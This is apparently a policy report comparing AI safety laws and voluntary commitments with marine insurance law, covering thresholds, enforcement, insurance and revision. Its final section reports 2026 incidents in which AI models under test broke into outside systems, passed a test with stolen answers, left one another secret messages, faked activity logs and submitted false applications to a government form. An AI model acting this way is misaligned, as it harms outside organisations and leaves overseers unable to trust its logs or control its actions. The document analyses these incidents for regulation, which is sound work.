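The EU's AI Act regulates general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks, on two levels. According to CSIS, a provider of a model trained with at least 10^23 operations has basic duties on technical documentation and copyright. The provider must also publish a summary of the training content, according to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026). At 10^25 operations, the provider must also evaluate the model, assess and reduce its risks, protect it against cyberattack and report serious incidents.

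The Act states the four extra duties broadly, and the voluntary Code of Practice supplies the details. For example, the Code requires outside evaluation unless the model is similar to one already considered safe or the provider can't find a qualified evaluator. A country that copied only the Act would have to write its own code or adopt the EU's.

Most of the large developers have signed the Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). Elon Musk's X signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta has not signed. The Act still binds companies that don't sign, but they have to show in some other way that they comply.

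Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand information, ask for access to a model, require a provider to reduce risks, and have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). A company with a turnover of €10 billion could therefore be fined €300 million, compared with $1 million per violation in California. The Commission prefers to begin with private talks, which it calls "technical compliance dialogues", and to use its formal powers only if those are not enough.

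EU legislators have postponed the rules for certain high-risk uses of AI until December 2027. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explains that this delay does not directly affect the Commission's powers over general-purpose models.

### South Korea, Britain and China

South Korea's framework act on AI took effect on 22 January 2026. Like the EU's Act, it covers many uses of AI in one statute and adds duties for the largest models, but it uses the American threshold of 10^26 operations, combined with other conditions. A company above the threshold must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life and have a way of monitoring safety incidents. The maximum fine is 30 million won, or about $20,000, and the government promised a grace period of at least a year before imposing any. The duties resemble Europe's on paper, but the EU's maximum fine is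 at least several hundred times higher.

Britain has relied mainly on voluntary arrangements. The government's AI Security Institute tests models that companies agree to submit. LaCasse's *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia were among the companies that accepted ten "Dumfries House Principles" in early December 2026. The Ditchley Foundation, a nonprofit, drafted the principles, which followed a meeting with King Charles III. Parliament had no part in this, so the government cannot enforce the principles.

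China's main rules on generative AI date from August 2023 and mainly govern what a service shows the public. A company whose service could influence public opinion must carry out a security assessment and register its algorithm with the authorities. Its output must also respect "core socialist values". These rules apply regardless of how much computing power the company used for training, and they give officials considerable power over what companies release. A separate governance framework, revised in September 2025, discusses weapons and loss of control, but it is non-binding guidance.

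| | EU | South Korea | Britain | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main instrument | AI Act, with a voluntary code | Framework act | Voluntary testing and pledges | Measures on generative AI services |
| Models with the heaviest safety duties | From 10^25 operations, or chosen by the Commission | From 10^26 operations, with other conditions | None set by statute | No computing threshold |
| Main enforcer | European Commission | Ministry of Science and ICT | None for the pledges | Cyberspace Administration and other agencies |
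| Maximum fine | €15 million or 3% of turnover | 30 million won | None for the pledges | Depends on other statutes |

### Would one model count in both Europe and California?

CSIS calls the four duties shared by the nine texts it compares "an emerging global baseline". Six of the nine are American state bills, including one that California's governor vetoed. The other three are the EU's Code, the Seoul commitments and Anthropic's proposal for legislators. The comparison includes no Korean, British or Chinese law. It is good evidence that American state legislators, the EU and a group of Western companies agree on these duties, but rather weak evidence about the rest of the world.

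CSIS also found that the texts differ on which companies and models they cover, which risks a developer must consider and what counts as a catastrophe. Suppose a company with $2 billion in annual revenue trains a model with 4 × 10^25 operations and sells access to it in Paris and San Francisco. The training compute is four times the EU's threshold, so the company must notify the Commission, evaluate the model, assess and reduce its risks, and report serious incidents.

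The same model is at 40% of California's threshold of 10^26. If the company has trained nothing larger, it is not a frontier developer under SB 53, however high its revenue, so it does not have to publish a safety framework or report a critical safety incident. CSIS reports that in May 2026 the research group Epoch AI tracked around fifteen models between the two thresholds and only three above both. Since companies often keep their computing figures secret, the true numbers are probably higher.

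Now suppose the company trains the model further, to a total of 1.2 × 10^26 operations, which brings it under both laws. A criminal then uses the model to run a fraud that costs its victims $200 million. Under the EU's rules, serious harm to property is a serious incident, and a provider has fifteen days to report it under the Code. The company probably doesn't have to report the fraud to California, because the loss is well below $1 billion, nobody has died or been injured, and the model has not deceived its developer.

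Legislators could easily agree on a single computing threshold, but they would find it harder to agree on which harms to include. The Code requires companies to consider risks to fundamental rights, which the EU sets out in its own charter. A country that copied that clause would presumably apply the rights in its own constitution, so the same words could require a different assessment there.

The whistleblower rules a text needs also depend on the law around it. CSIS notes that the Code contains little on the subject, but a separate EU directive already provides strict protection. California's legislature had to put detailed rules into SB 53. If a country without a similar directive copied the European text, its employees would have little protection. Many of California's rules would be unnecessary in Europe.

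### What does a country need besides the text?

The Marine Insurance Act needed little from a state besides courts, because shipowners and insurers gathered the evidence themselves. Under an AI safety law, the state has to look for violations itself, so it needs an agency, people who can test models, access to confidential information and penalties a large company will take seriously.

The EU has struggled to assemble these, despite having more resources than almost any government that might copy its law. In July 2026 a Commission official told Soares that its AI Office had 145 staff, including 38 in the AI safety team and 34 in regulation and compliance. The Commission had proposed another 38 posts, subject to the 2027 budget. Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* puts the safety unit at more than 40 people, most of them with technical backgrounds.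 Lawfare says a report by the organisation Pour Demain recommended at least 160 people for general-purpose models alone by 2030, which is more than the whole office employed in July 2026.

Salaries add to the difficulty. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* reported that the office had recently advertised jobs at between $55,000 and $120,000, with tax advantages, while technical staff at the leading companies can easily earn seven figures. A poorer country would compete for the same people with less money.

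Access to information is also a problem. In July 2026 an AI agent running on two OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), an article from the Chinese business news service Yicai, reports that Brando Benifei, who had steered the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU learned of the break-in from a company blog post. It also reports that by March 2026 only eight member states had told the Commission which authority would be their single point of contact, though the deadline was August 2025. Those national authorities oversee AI systems other than frontier models, but appointing a contact point is about the easiest step in setting up a regulator.

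If a country of five million people with no AI agency and no frontier developer enacted SB 53 word for word, the duty to publish frameworks would add as little for its citizens as it did for New Yorkers. The confidential summaries of risks from internal use might do harm, because a poorly secured office would attract thieves. Fines might not work either. If a developer earns $3 million a year in the country, three fines of $1 million would use up a year's revenue, and the developer might prefer to leave.

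Incident reports could still be worth having. An official who learned within 72 hours, or even 15 days, that someone was using a model to attack banks could warn local banks, and this would take only a few competent staff. A sensible legislature might therefore copy the reporting clause and leave out much of the rest. It could also rely on a larger regulator's findings, as EU members in effect do. Estonia doesn't need its own team to test frontier models, because the AI Office works for all 27 states. A small country outside such a union would have to trust a foreign agency it doesn't control.

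### Do governments want the same rule?

Insurers and shipowners both gained from a common marine insurance law, and a country gained little from having a different one. But a government may gain a good deal from regulating AI less strictly than its rivals do.

A simple example with invented numbers shows the problem. Two countries each host an AI developer. Strict rules cost a country 3 units in lost investment, but they make both countries safer, which is worth 2 units to each. The payoffs, with the first country's listed first, are:

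| | Second country strict | Second country lax |
|---|---|---|
| First country strict | 1, 1 | −1, 2 |
| First country lax | 2, −1 | 0, 0 |

Both countries prefer strict rules everywhere to lax rules everywhere, but each does better by being lax, whatever the other does. Enacting a common text wouldn't solve this, because either country could enact it and then not enforce it.

Distrust between governments makes matters worse. Anyone could read an English or Singaporean judgment on a marine policy and see how the court had applied the Act, but the Commission's compliance dialogues are private, and much of what companies tell regulators is confidential. A foreign government therefore can't easily tell whether a regulator is being strict, patient or negligent. If it suspects negligence, it has less reason to be strict itself.

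American policy partly supports this pessimistic view. According to CSIS, the Trump administration's main aim is for the United States to win the global AI race, particularly against China. In June 2026 the federal government barred non-US citizens from using two of Anthropic's models, Mythos and Fable. Soares reports that when the EU announced an €890 million fine on Google under a separate law on digital markets, President Trump accused it of "robbing" American companies and warned that it would face consequences. A government that strictly enforces AI rules against American developers has to expect similar threats.

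Those who are more hopeful about common rules reply that market access can change the incentives. Suppose in the example that a strict country restricts products from a lax one, and the lax country loses 2 units as a result. A country facing a strict partner now gets 1 for being strict and 0 for being lax, so it does better by being strict. If both are lax, neither has a reason to become strict first unless it expects the other to follow. A government with a large market could accept the initial loss of 1 unit and lead the other country to follow. The Commission's power to restrict or recall a model gives it this kind of influence, provided American retaliation doesn't make that power too damaging to use.

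The other part of the reply is that countries share the danger. A model that finds software vulnerabilities can threaten hospitals and banks far from where its developer trained it. This danger has already made the Trump administration, which opposes regulation, somewhat more cautious. After Anthropic restricted Mythos in April 2026, the White House briefly considered government review of the most capable models before release, though the executive order it issued in June made this voluntary. A federal agency also agreed with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to test their models before release, as it already had with Anthropic and OpenAI. But these are domestic arrangements that the administration controls, and it did not need a foreign text to make them.

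### What governments accepted in Paris

On 9 November 2026 President Emmanuel Macron of France hosted a meeting that produced the *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (Élysée, 2026). It promises a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks, supported by shared technical standards. Signatories also agree to publish the non-sensitive results of their evaluations in a standard format, create a public repository for them, and share information about serious incidents.

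The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign the Paris call for AI safety and security, although the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the discussions (Stanciuc, *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*, 2026). The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway as the government signatories. The Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), published a day later, adds Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone. It also lists nine companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI. South Korea is on neither list.

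Google did not sign the Paris Call, but it did sign the EU's Code, which is more demanding. Both are voluntary, but signing the Code gives a company a convenient way to comply with a binding law in a large market, and Google would have got nothing comparable from the Paris Call. This fits the argument about market access, although Meta signed neither document.

Governments had agreed more widely in 2023, when the EU and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed the declaration at Britain's AI safety summit at Bletchley Park, according to Computer Weekly. That declaration was easier to sign because it mostly recognised risks and called for cooperation. American politics had also changed by 2026, so it is hard to tell how much the declaration's content explains the wider agreement.

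Other recent declarations have attracted different groups of countries. On 21 September 2026 leaders from more than twenty countries called for stronger human oversight of the most advanced AI, but France did not sign, according to Le Monde Informatique's *Appel à renforcer le contrôle de l'IA*. A week after the Paris meeting, the United States, South Korea, India, Singapore and others signed the San Francisco Declaration on preventing the unauthorised transfer or misuse of sensitive technology. *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology* (Combs, 2026) lists ten signatory countries, of which only Britain and Japan had also signed in Paris. The American government therefore joined a declaration on protecting the technology from others, but not the Paris declaration on evaluating its risks.

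The Paris Call sets no deadlines, and Stanciuc points out that it has no shared risk limits. The French safety group CeSIA complained that it lacks enforcement power. Developers promise to support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", which gives them wide discretion to decline. They also promise to comply with safety standards "established or recognized by competent national authorities". Each government therefore decides what those standards contain, and Britain could sign without having a frontier AI statute.

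The companies did, however, go further than American law in one respect, by promising to have ways to shut down their models, including during training and internal use. CSIS found no such duty in any of the newer state bills, after the one in California's vetoed SB 1047 met opposition.

Even this short declaration exists in more than one version. The French and Dutch copies call for urgent results in "transparency, incident reporting, risk management and verification", but the Canadian copy leaves out "verification". The most likely explanation is that Canada posted an earlier draft, since nothing suggests that it objected to the word.

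*Sécurité internationale de l'IA* (Libnanews, 2026) reports that the British government wants to take international AI standards to the G20, a group of large economies that includes the United States and China, in 2027. For a small country, the most useful part of the Paris Call may be the public repository. Officials who could never test a frontier model themselves could use it to read and compare other people's test results without first enacting any law.

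## Can a common standard spread among AI developers without a statute?

The AI developers that signed President Macron's declaration in November 2026 promised to have ways to shut down their models, which the laws of California, New York and Illinois do not require. Marine insurance gives some reason to think a common practice can spread without a statute. Much of what shipowners and insurers followed came from the London market's standard policy forms rather than the Marine Insurance Act 1906, and insurers abroad used those forms whether or not their legislatures had copied the Act.

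### The Lloyd's policy and the Institute Clauses

For at least 250 years the basic marine insurance document was the S.G. policy (probably short for "ship and goods") used at Lloyd's, the London market where underwriters insure ships and cargo in return for a premium. According to i-law's *Marine Insurance Legislation*, Lloyd's officially adopted the form in 1779, but underwriters had already used much the same wording for at least fifty years. Parliament printed the form in a schedule to the 1906 Act but said only that a policy "may" follow it, so insurers could use other wording.

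Underwriters were slow to replace the old marine policy form. George, in *The New Institute Cargo Clauses*, remarks that an importer in the 1970s whose goods arrived damaged needed a working knowledge of English "in its Shakespearian form". Underwriters had kept the policy usable by attaching extra terms, the Institute Clauses, named after the Institute of London Underwriters. O'May, in *The New Marine Policy and Institute Clauses*, thought the old form had survived largely out of habit and because "it worked".

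The London market introduced a new policy and cargo clauses at the start of 1982, and new hull clauses, which cover the ship itself, on 1 October 1983. UNCTAD, the United Nations body on trade and development, had recommended changes, but the London market drafted the clauses. Parks (1983), in *The New Hull Clauses*, complained of "impenetrable" secrecy around the drafting committee, which released no draft until eight months before the hull clauses took effect.

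London's wording dominated despite the secrecy. UNCTAD's 1978 paper *Types of Marine Cargo Covers* found that most insurance markets, including African ones, used the same cargo covers as London. The model clauses that an UNCTAD working group wrote in the 1980s closely resembled London's new ones.

A market body could make these changes without Parliament because most of the Act consists of default rules, which the parties can replace by contract. New wording also reached shipowners quickly, since hull policies usually run for a fixed period and insurers can offer new terms at renewal. London's practice of sharing each risk among several underwriters probably helped too. Shapiro explains in *Navigating a Risk-Filled Sea* that a broker agrees the main terms with a lead underwriter and then takes them to others, often fifteen to twenty in all. With a standard wording, none of them has to study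 a new contract.

Customers could still resist new clauses. The 1995 hull clauses were less favourable to shipowners than the 1983 clauses, and Allen (1995) reports in *The Institute Time Clauses-Hulls 1/11/95* that the International Chamber of Shipping and groups of Asian and Greek shipowners threatened to take their business to other markets. The 1983 clauses stayed in use alongside the new ones. The cargo clauses changed again in January 2009, according to Peat (2009) in *Revised cargo insurance terms clarify long-held anomalies*. The market had kept one form for centuries but then revised both sets of clauses within three decades, while Parliament had still not changed the Act's core duties.

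### The Seoul commitments and company frameworks

Safety frameworks are AI's closest equivalent to a standard policy form. They spread before any statute required them, though California now requires large developers to publish one. The best known are Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework.

In May 2024, twenty companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul, agreeing to practices that a few developers already followed. They promised to publish a framework, set thresholds for severe risks, and withhold a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. CSIS thinks the text is light-touch probably because of bargaining with the companies in the weeks before the summit. For instance, the commitments don't mention protection for whistleblowers, although most of the other texts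 that CSIS compared do.

Comparisons of the published frameworks find much in common. CSIS cites a 2025 report from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, which compared several of them with the safety measures in the EU's Code of Practice and found that they largely matched. But companies with similar frameworks differ in how much they do. The Future of Life Institute's 2025 *AI Safety Index* found that only three of seven companies reported substantive testing for dangerous capabilities linked to large-scale risks such as bioterrorism. Project Midas's tracker graded companies on the Seoul commitments, giving Anthropic a B− and the other leading developers a C or worse.

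The Future of Life Institute campaigns for stricter rules on AI, so its overall judgements may be harsh, but it is fairly easy to check whether a company reports a test. The index predates California's law, so companies may report more now.

Insurers who used the Institute Clauses sold cover on the same wording, so a court's interpretation of that wording applied to all of them. AI developers have adopted a common type of document, the safety framework, but each writes its own, so the terms vary. A closer parallel would need a body to write common terms and a reason for companies to accept them.

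### The White House Accord

Six companies took a step towards such a body on 29 September 2026, when their leaders and President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is the administration's name for AI in general. The signatories were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, which is part of SpaceX. As Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes it, the two-page text calls on companies that train and deploy frontier models to set up four layers of control:

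- Internal controls should monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and use, including cyber, biological and chemical risks, and should stop models from breaking into computer systems.
- An internal team should check that these controls work and that the company fixes any faults.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator should assess the controls as well.
- An independent committee of the board should receive reports from all of them and oversee the repairs.

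The accord had no deadlines until 3 December, when the companies met the administration's AI task force. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, they agreed to form the internal teams and hire the outside auditors by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum internal standards for the controls in place by 31 January 2027. They will also "aim" to have a board committee review compliance by the end of January. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

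The deadline for hiring auditors therefore falls a month before the deadline for the standards that the auditors would apply. The standards are also "internal", so there could be six different sets. An auditor might find that each company meets its own standards without showing that any two companies are equally safe. But the companies also agreed to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices. If those meetings produce a shared text, the group will have done for AI controls roughly what the London committee did for hull insurance.

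The accord creates no legal duties. Trump called it morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) also quotes him calling it "almost like a constitution", and reports that he was considering a ten-person board to police AI safety. Companies may be more likely to keep a promise to the White House than one made at a summit, because the federal government buys AI and controls its export. It had already used export controls against two Anthropic models in June. But a company has less to fear from breaking the accord if the president loses interest in it.

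The accord also covers much less of the industry than the Seoul commitments did. All six signatories are American (Hiscott and Hendrycks 2026, *AISN #83*), and one of them, Nvidia, is mainly a chipmaker. Foreign insurers adopted London's clauses partly because they wanted London's reinsurance, but a Chinese developer has no comparable reason to adopt standards from a group of American competitors.

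### How marine insurers enforced a safety standard

Insurers could supply the penalty that the accord lacks. In shipping, they usually refuse to insure a ship unless it is "in class". To get a ship in class, the owner hires a classification society, whose surveyors check the hull and machinery against the society's technical standards. Withholding insurance can be a powerful penalty. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026) reports that in 2012 the United States and its European allies cut off liability insurance for tankers carrying Iranian oil. Nearly all major oil ports require this insurance, so the tankers could not unload, and Iran's exports collapsed.

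The early history of classification is less reassuring. Shapiro recounts that underwriters originally owned and produced Lloyd's Register, a catalogue of ships that had met its survey standards. Shipowners thought the standards were unfair to older ships and started a rival register, which critics accused of leniency. Lloyd's Register then relaxed its own rules to compete. Underwriters lost confidence in both, and the two registers eventually merged, with shipowners and underwriters among the managers.

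The same pressure exists today because the shipowner chooses and pays the society. When the American Bureau of Shipping made its surveys stricter, twenty owners left it. Another owner moved an oil tanker to a less prominent society to avoid a survey, and the tanker later sank and caused an enormous spill. The leading societies have responded by forming an association that issues joint standards, audits its members' surveys, and has expelled a member whose surveys were deficient.

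Developers will choose and pay their auditors under both the White House accord and the Illinois law. If one auditor is strict, a developer could look for another. Illinois forbids fees that depend on the findings, but an auditor who wants the contract renewed still has a reason to be lenient. The shipping example suggests that AI auditors would need to follow common standards and be audited themselves.

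Insurers also learn less from classification than one might expect. They know more about an owner's past claims than about the condition of a particular ship. Shapiro cites evidence that underwriters refused to charge lower premiums for ships classed by members of the association. Classification seems to have worked mainly as a condition of getting insurance at all. This matters for AI because many insurers are now deciding whether to cover it.

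### Why insurers are excluding AI

Insurers can't use their policies to enforce an AI safety standard if they refuse to cover AI. More than 60 American property and casualty insurers filed to exclude AI from their policies in 2026, and state regulators approved over 80% of the requests, according to CSIS. The insurer W.R. Berkley proposed to exclude any claim involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI. Read literally, that wording means a business could lose cover for a claim merely because the plaintiff alleged that AI was involved. Insurers don't have to use an approved exclusion, and AIG, which obtained one, says it has no current plans to.

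Insurers adopted the exclusions partly because they can't see how their customers use AI. A surveyor can inspect an engine room, but an underwriter often doesn't know which models a business runs or whether anyone checks their output. The riskiest businesses are also likely to be the keenest buyers, and a business may become careless once it has cover.

Another reason is that many losses from AI could happen at the same time. When a ship sinks in the Atlantic, ships in the Pacific are no more likely to sink, so an insurer can pay for one loss with premiums from the others. But a fault in a widely used AI model could harm thousands of people at once. Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon said that insurers could not afford a mistake by one AI provider that "ends up as 1,000 or 10,000 losses".

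AI developers can buy little insurance compared with what they might have to pay. OpenAI reportedly had up to $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks in 2025, while Anthropic agreed to a $1.5 billion copyright settlement. Both companies have reportedly considered captives, which are subsidiaries that insure their parent company. A developer that insures itself does not have to satisfy an outside underwriter, so a large one could probably avoid an insurer's safety standard altogether.

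Insurers responded similarly to cyberattacks, excluding digital losses from ordinary policies and then building a separate market that took about twenty years to mature. In a 2025 study discussed by CSIS, Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff concluded that cyber insurance largely failed as a form of regulation. Insurers competed on price and breadth of cover, asked for little security and enforced it inconsistently. By reimbursing ransoms, they arguably also helped finance the criminals. A market for AI insurance could grow in the same way and do little for safety.

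### Would independent verification help?

CSIS accepts this account of cyber insurance but thinks AI insurance could turn out differently. In its view, cyber insurers failed because they could not see inside their customers' systems, did not pool data on incidents, and never agreed on standards that an auditor could check. It therefore recommends a national database of AI incidents and state licences for "independent verification organisations", which would test AI systems against measurable standards. Insurers could then rely on these organisations' certificates, much as marine underwriters rely on a ship's class.

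On a small scale, companies already accept an AI safety standard without a statute, because meeting it lets them buy insurance. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a San Francisco firm, sells cover of up to $50 million to businesses that meet its AIUC-1 standard for AI agents. Outside evaluators test the systems every quarter. Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey, two insurance law scholars, argued in May 2026 that fears about insuring AI would prove "exaggerated or unwarranted", and products like this support their argument.

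But a $50 million policy is unlikely to influence a developer that can pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit. The standard may have more effect on the many businesses that use AI agents and whose customers expect them to carry insurance. Underwriters would also find the strongest models hardest to assess. Developers restrict access to some of them, and the reinsurance broker Gallagher Re warned in June 2026 that this left insurers to "price uncertainty rather than risk".

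Much of what CSIS proposes would also need legislation. Connecticut passed a law in 2026 that lets the state license up to five verification organisations in a pilot from July 2027. Participation is voluntary, but companies that pass gain evidence that courts must give a defined weight, which only a legislature can require. Schwarcz and Wolff likewise want regulators to require incident data, because they doubt that insurers will collect it themselves. CSIS's enthusiasm for verification deserves some caution, since its research received funding from Fathom, the nonprofit that developed the idea.

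### Who bears the loss?

The most important difference between marine and AI insurance is who bears the loss, and better information would not change that. When an insured ship or cargo is lost, its insurer and owner bear most of the loss, and the policy determines how much each bears. Much of the harm from an AI failure would fall on people who had no part in any contract.

Suppose a ship is worth £10 million and a £50,000 repair would reduce the chance of losing it by one percentage point. The repair would prevent £100,000 of losses on average. After its cost, the owner and the insurer together gain £50,000, so they have good reason to agree on a clause that requires the repair.

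Suppose a $20 million safeguard would reduce by one percentage point the chance of an AI failure that costs $10 billion. The safeguard would save society $100 million in expected losses. But if the developer and its insurer would never have to pay more than $1 billion, it would save them only $10 million, so they will leave it out. A clear policy and an honest audit of the developer's compliance would not change this, because neither increases the amount the developer and insurer would have to pay.

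The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 was a mild example of AI models harming an outside company. OpenAI's models caused the damage during a test, and Hugging Face had little leverage over OpenAI because the two had no contract. Hugging Face asked for a full log of what the models had done and for $100 million in computing power for community defences. OpenAI had not agreed to these requests when CSIS published its account.

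Even paying customers may recover little of their losses. OpenAI's standard business terms limit its liability to what the customer paid in the previous twelve months, although it separately protects customers against some intellectual property claims. Under this limit, a business that paid $200,000 in that period and lost $5 million could recover at most 4% of its loss.

Developers have reasons besides liability to avoid a disaster, which would frighten customers and invite regulation. Shipping isn't entirely different either, since ships can injure people and pollute coasts. Hull insurers traditionally covered only three-quarters of an owner's liability for a collision, so that the owner still had a reason to navigate carefully. Owners then formed the protection and indemnity clubs, which now cover the remaining quarter along with liabilities such as pollution. Afroze (2026), in *When Algorithms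 Sail Without Owners*, reports that twelve clubs insure over 90% of the world's large commercial ships and can raise fees or refuse cover for members that break their safety rules.

The clubs are the best evidence that an industry can police harm to outsiders, but they had the help of statutes. According to Afroze, shipowners created the first club in 1855 because a British Act of 1854 had exposed them to new liabilities. The law now requires insurance for ships carrying certain cargoes. It also limits what shipowners can owe, which makes cover cheaper and easier to find.

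Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, wants governments to require liability insurance from AI developers, as they do from operators of nuclear plants. Afroze proposes mutual pools modelled on the clubs, at first for AI in finance, healthcare and employment. The pools would compensate victims without making them prove who was at fault. Organisations above a certain size would have to join, for example those that use AI to make more than 10,000 employment decisions a year. Afroze expects that if membership were voluntary, the companies with the weakest safeguards would join and the careful ones would stay out.

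## How can copied AI rules be revised as capabilities change?

The London insurance market could change its standard clauses without Parliament, and shipowners received the new wording when they renewed their policies. A statute changes only by a legislative vote, so updating one that several states have copied requires a vote in each state.

Parliament could wait 109 years before its major reform of the Marine Insurance Act 1906, but AI capabilities can change greatly between legislative sessions. In March 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation launched ARC-AGI-3, a test of reasoning in unfamiliar environments. People could solve every environment, while the most capable AI models scored under 1%. By November OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 70.3% on the standard setup and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 79%, according to Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*. The test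 doesn't measure danger, and no AI safety law depends on it. But legislators who define a risk by what models can do today may find the definition out of date within a year.

### A simple model of revision

Suppose several jurisdictions have copied a standard that an outside body revises an average of *r* times a year. A jurisdiction that has fallen behind catches up at an average rate of *a* per year, so its average delay is 1/*a* years. This model assumes that revisions and catch-ups happen at random times and at constant average rates, that a jurisdiction always adopts the newest version when it acts, and that its delay doesn't depend on any other jurisdiction's.

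After each revision, the chance that a jurisdiction catches up before the next one is a/(a + r), where a is the rate at which it catches up and r is the rate of revision. This is also the share of time it spends on the current version.

Now take three jurisdictions. Just after a revision all of them are behind, and any of the three might act first, so the first catch-up arrives at a rate of 3a. The chance that it comes before the next revision is 3a/(3a + r). Two jurisdictions are then still behind, and after them one. At a random moment, the chance that all three are current is therefore:

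3a/(3a + r) × 2a/(2a + r) × a/(a + r)

For n jurisdictions, the product has one factor, ka/(ka + r), for each whole number k from 1 to n. The table gives three cases with invented delays.

| | Revisions | Average delay | Average share on current version | Chance all three are current |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marine insurance | One every 109 years | 10 years | 92% | 85% |
| AI law that legislatures amend | One a year | 2 years | 33% | 10% |
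| AI rule that updates almost automatically | One a year | 1 month | 92% | 86% |

Only the ratio of a to r matters. Marine insurance law could stay nearly uniform despite delays of a decade because there were so few revisions to adopt. If an AI standard changed every year, jurisdictions would have to adopt each revision in about a month to stay as uniform, and legislatures rarely work that fast. Even two years would be quick compared with arbitration law, where most early adopters still have the 1985 text.

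Ten years may be too short a delay to assume for marine insurance, since Australia and Singapore had not followed Britain's 2015 reform a decade later. With an average delay of 50 years, the share on the current version falls to 69% and all three match 48% of the time, which is still far better than the middle row.

The model assumes that each state's delay is independent, which probably makes AI law look worse than it is, because states watch one another. If three states always amended their laws together, all three would be current 33% of the time in the middle row instead of 10%. The model also counts jurisdictions as uniform only when they all have the newest version, though they can also be uniform when they all have the same outdated text.

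### Would the incidents of 2026 count under the definitions of 2025?

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and events that summer were a hard test of its definition of a reportable incident. In July, OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face. Anthropic then reviewed more than 141,000 records of its own cybersecurity tests and found three cases in which its models had entered outside organisations' systems, according to Xinhua's *Anthropic discloses real-world cyber evaluation incidents involving AI models* (2026). A misunderstanding between Anthropic and its testing partner had left the models with internet access, and they treated the outside systems as part of the exercise. Two of the three organisations did not know until Anthropic told them. Anthropic found no evidence of lasting harm or stolen data. It later disclosed a fourth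 case.

Anthropic's cases almost certainly did not have to be reported under SB 53. Nobody died or was injured, which rules out the clauses on stolen or altered model weights and on loss of control. The damage was far below $1 billion, which rules out the clause on catastrophic harm. The remaining clause covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic judged that its models had behaved recklessly, but it found no sign that they had tried to conceal anything in any of the four cases. The clause does not cover a model that breaks into a stranger's computer without hiding it from its developer. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, also reports that SB 53 did not cover the Anthropic cases.

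The OpenAI case is closer. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) goes through the deception clause one condition at a time. The models may have deceived OpenAI, since they tried to pass its test with stolen answers, but they may simply have used every means available. The clause excludes deception during "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior". KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reads this exclusion as covering OpenAI's test. Arnold and Llerena read it more narrowly, and the wording supports them, because OpenAI designed the test to measure hacking, not deception. The hardest condition to meet is that the incident "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk". Arnold and Llerena doubt that a break-in with limited losses and no injuries did so.

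A state official told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the OpenAI break-in "did not meet the threshold" for a report. Later that month, the research organisations METR and Redwood Research published an investigation which found, according to Mission Local, that OpenAI's agents had left one another secret messages and faked parts of their own activity logs. The faked logs are much better evidence of deception than the official had at the time. A regulator could now reasonably argue that the incident was reportable, although whether it met the condition about catastrophic risk would still be open to dispute.

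Arnold and Llerena object that a developer has to know whether its model was deceptive, and how much the risk has grown, before it knows whether it must report. A report is supposed to help officials find out both. New York and Illinois copied the same definition, so their shorter deadlines would not have helped.

OpenAI asked California to change the law on 21 August, ten days before the legislative session ended. *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*, in The Next Web, reports that the company wanted developers to monitor models during training and testing for "conduct that could bypass a third party's security controls" and compromise confidential information. Fortune (2026) adds that OpenAI asked for stronger cybersecurity requirements throughout development. The proposal would cover the Hugging Face break-in and, because of the word "could", probably most of Anthropic's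 cases too. But OpenAI addressed it to California, so New York and Illinois would have needed their own bills.

Further disclosures in October showed how quickly even the new wording could become outdated. Anthropic told the State Department that one of its models had submitted false applications through a public online form. An official said that nobody had processed the applications and that the model had not compromised any of the department's systems (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026, *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate*). OpenAI's wording would probably not cover this case, since the model does not seem to have bypassed any security controls.

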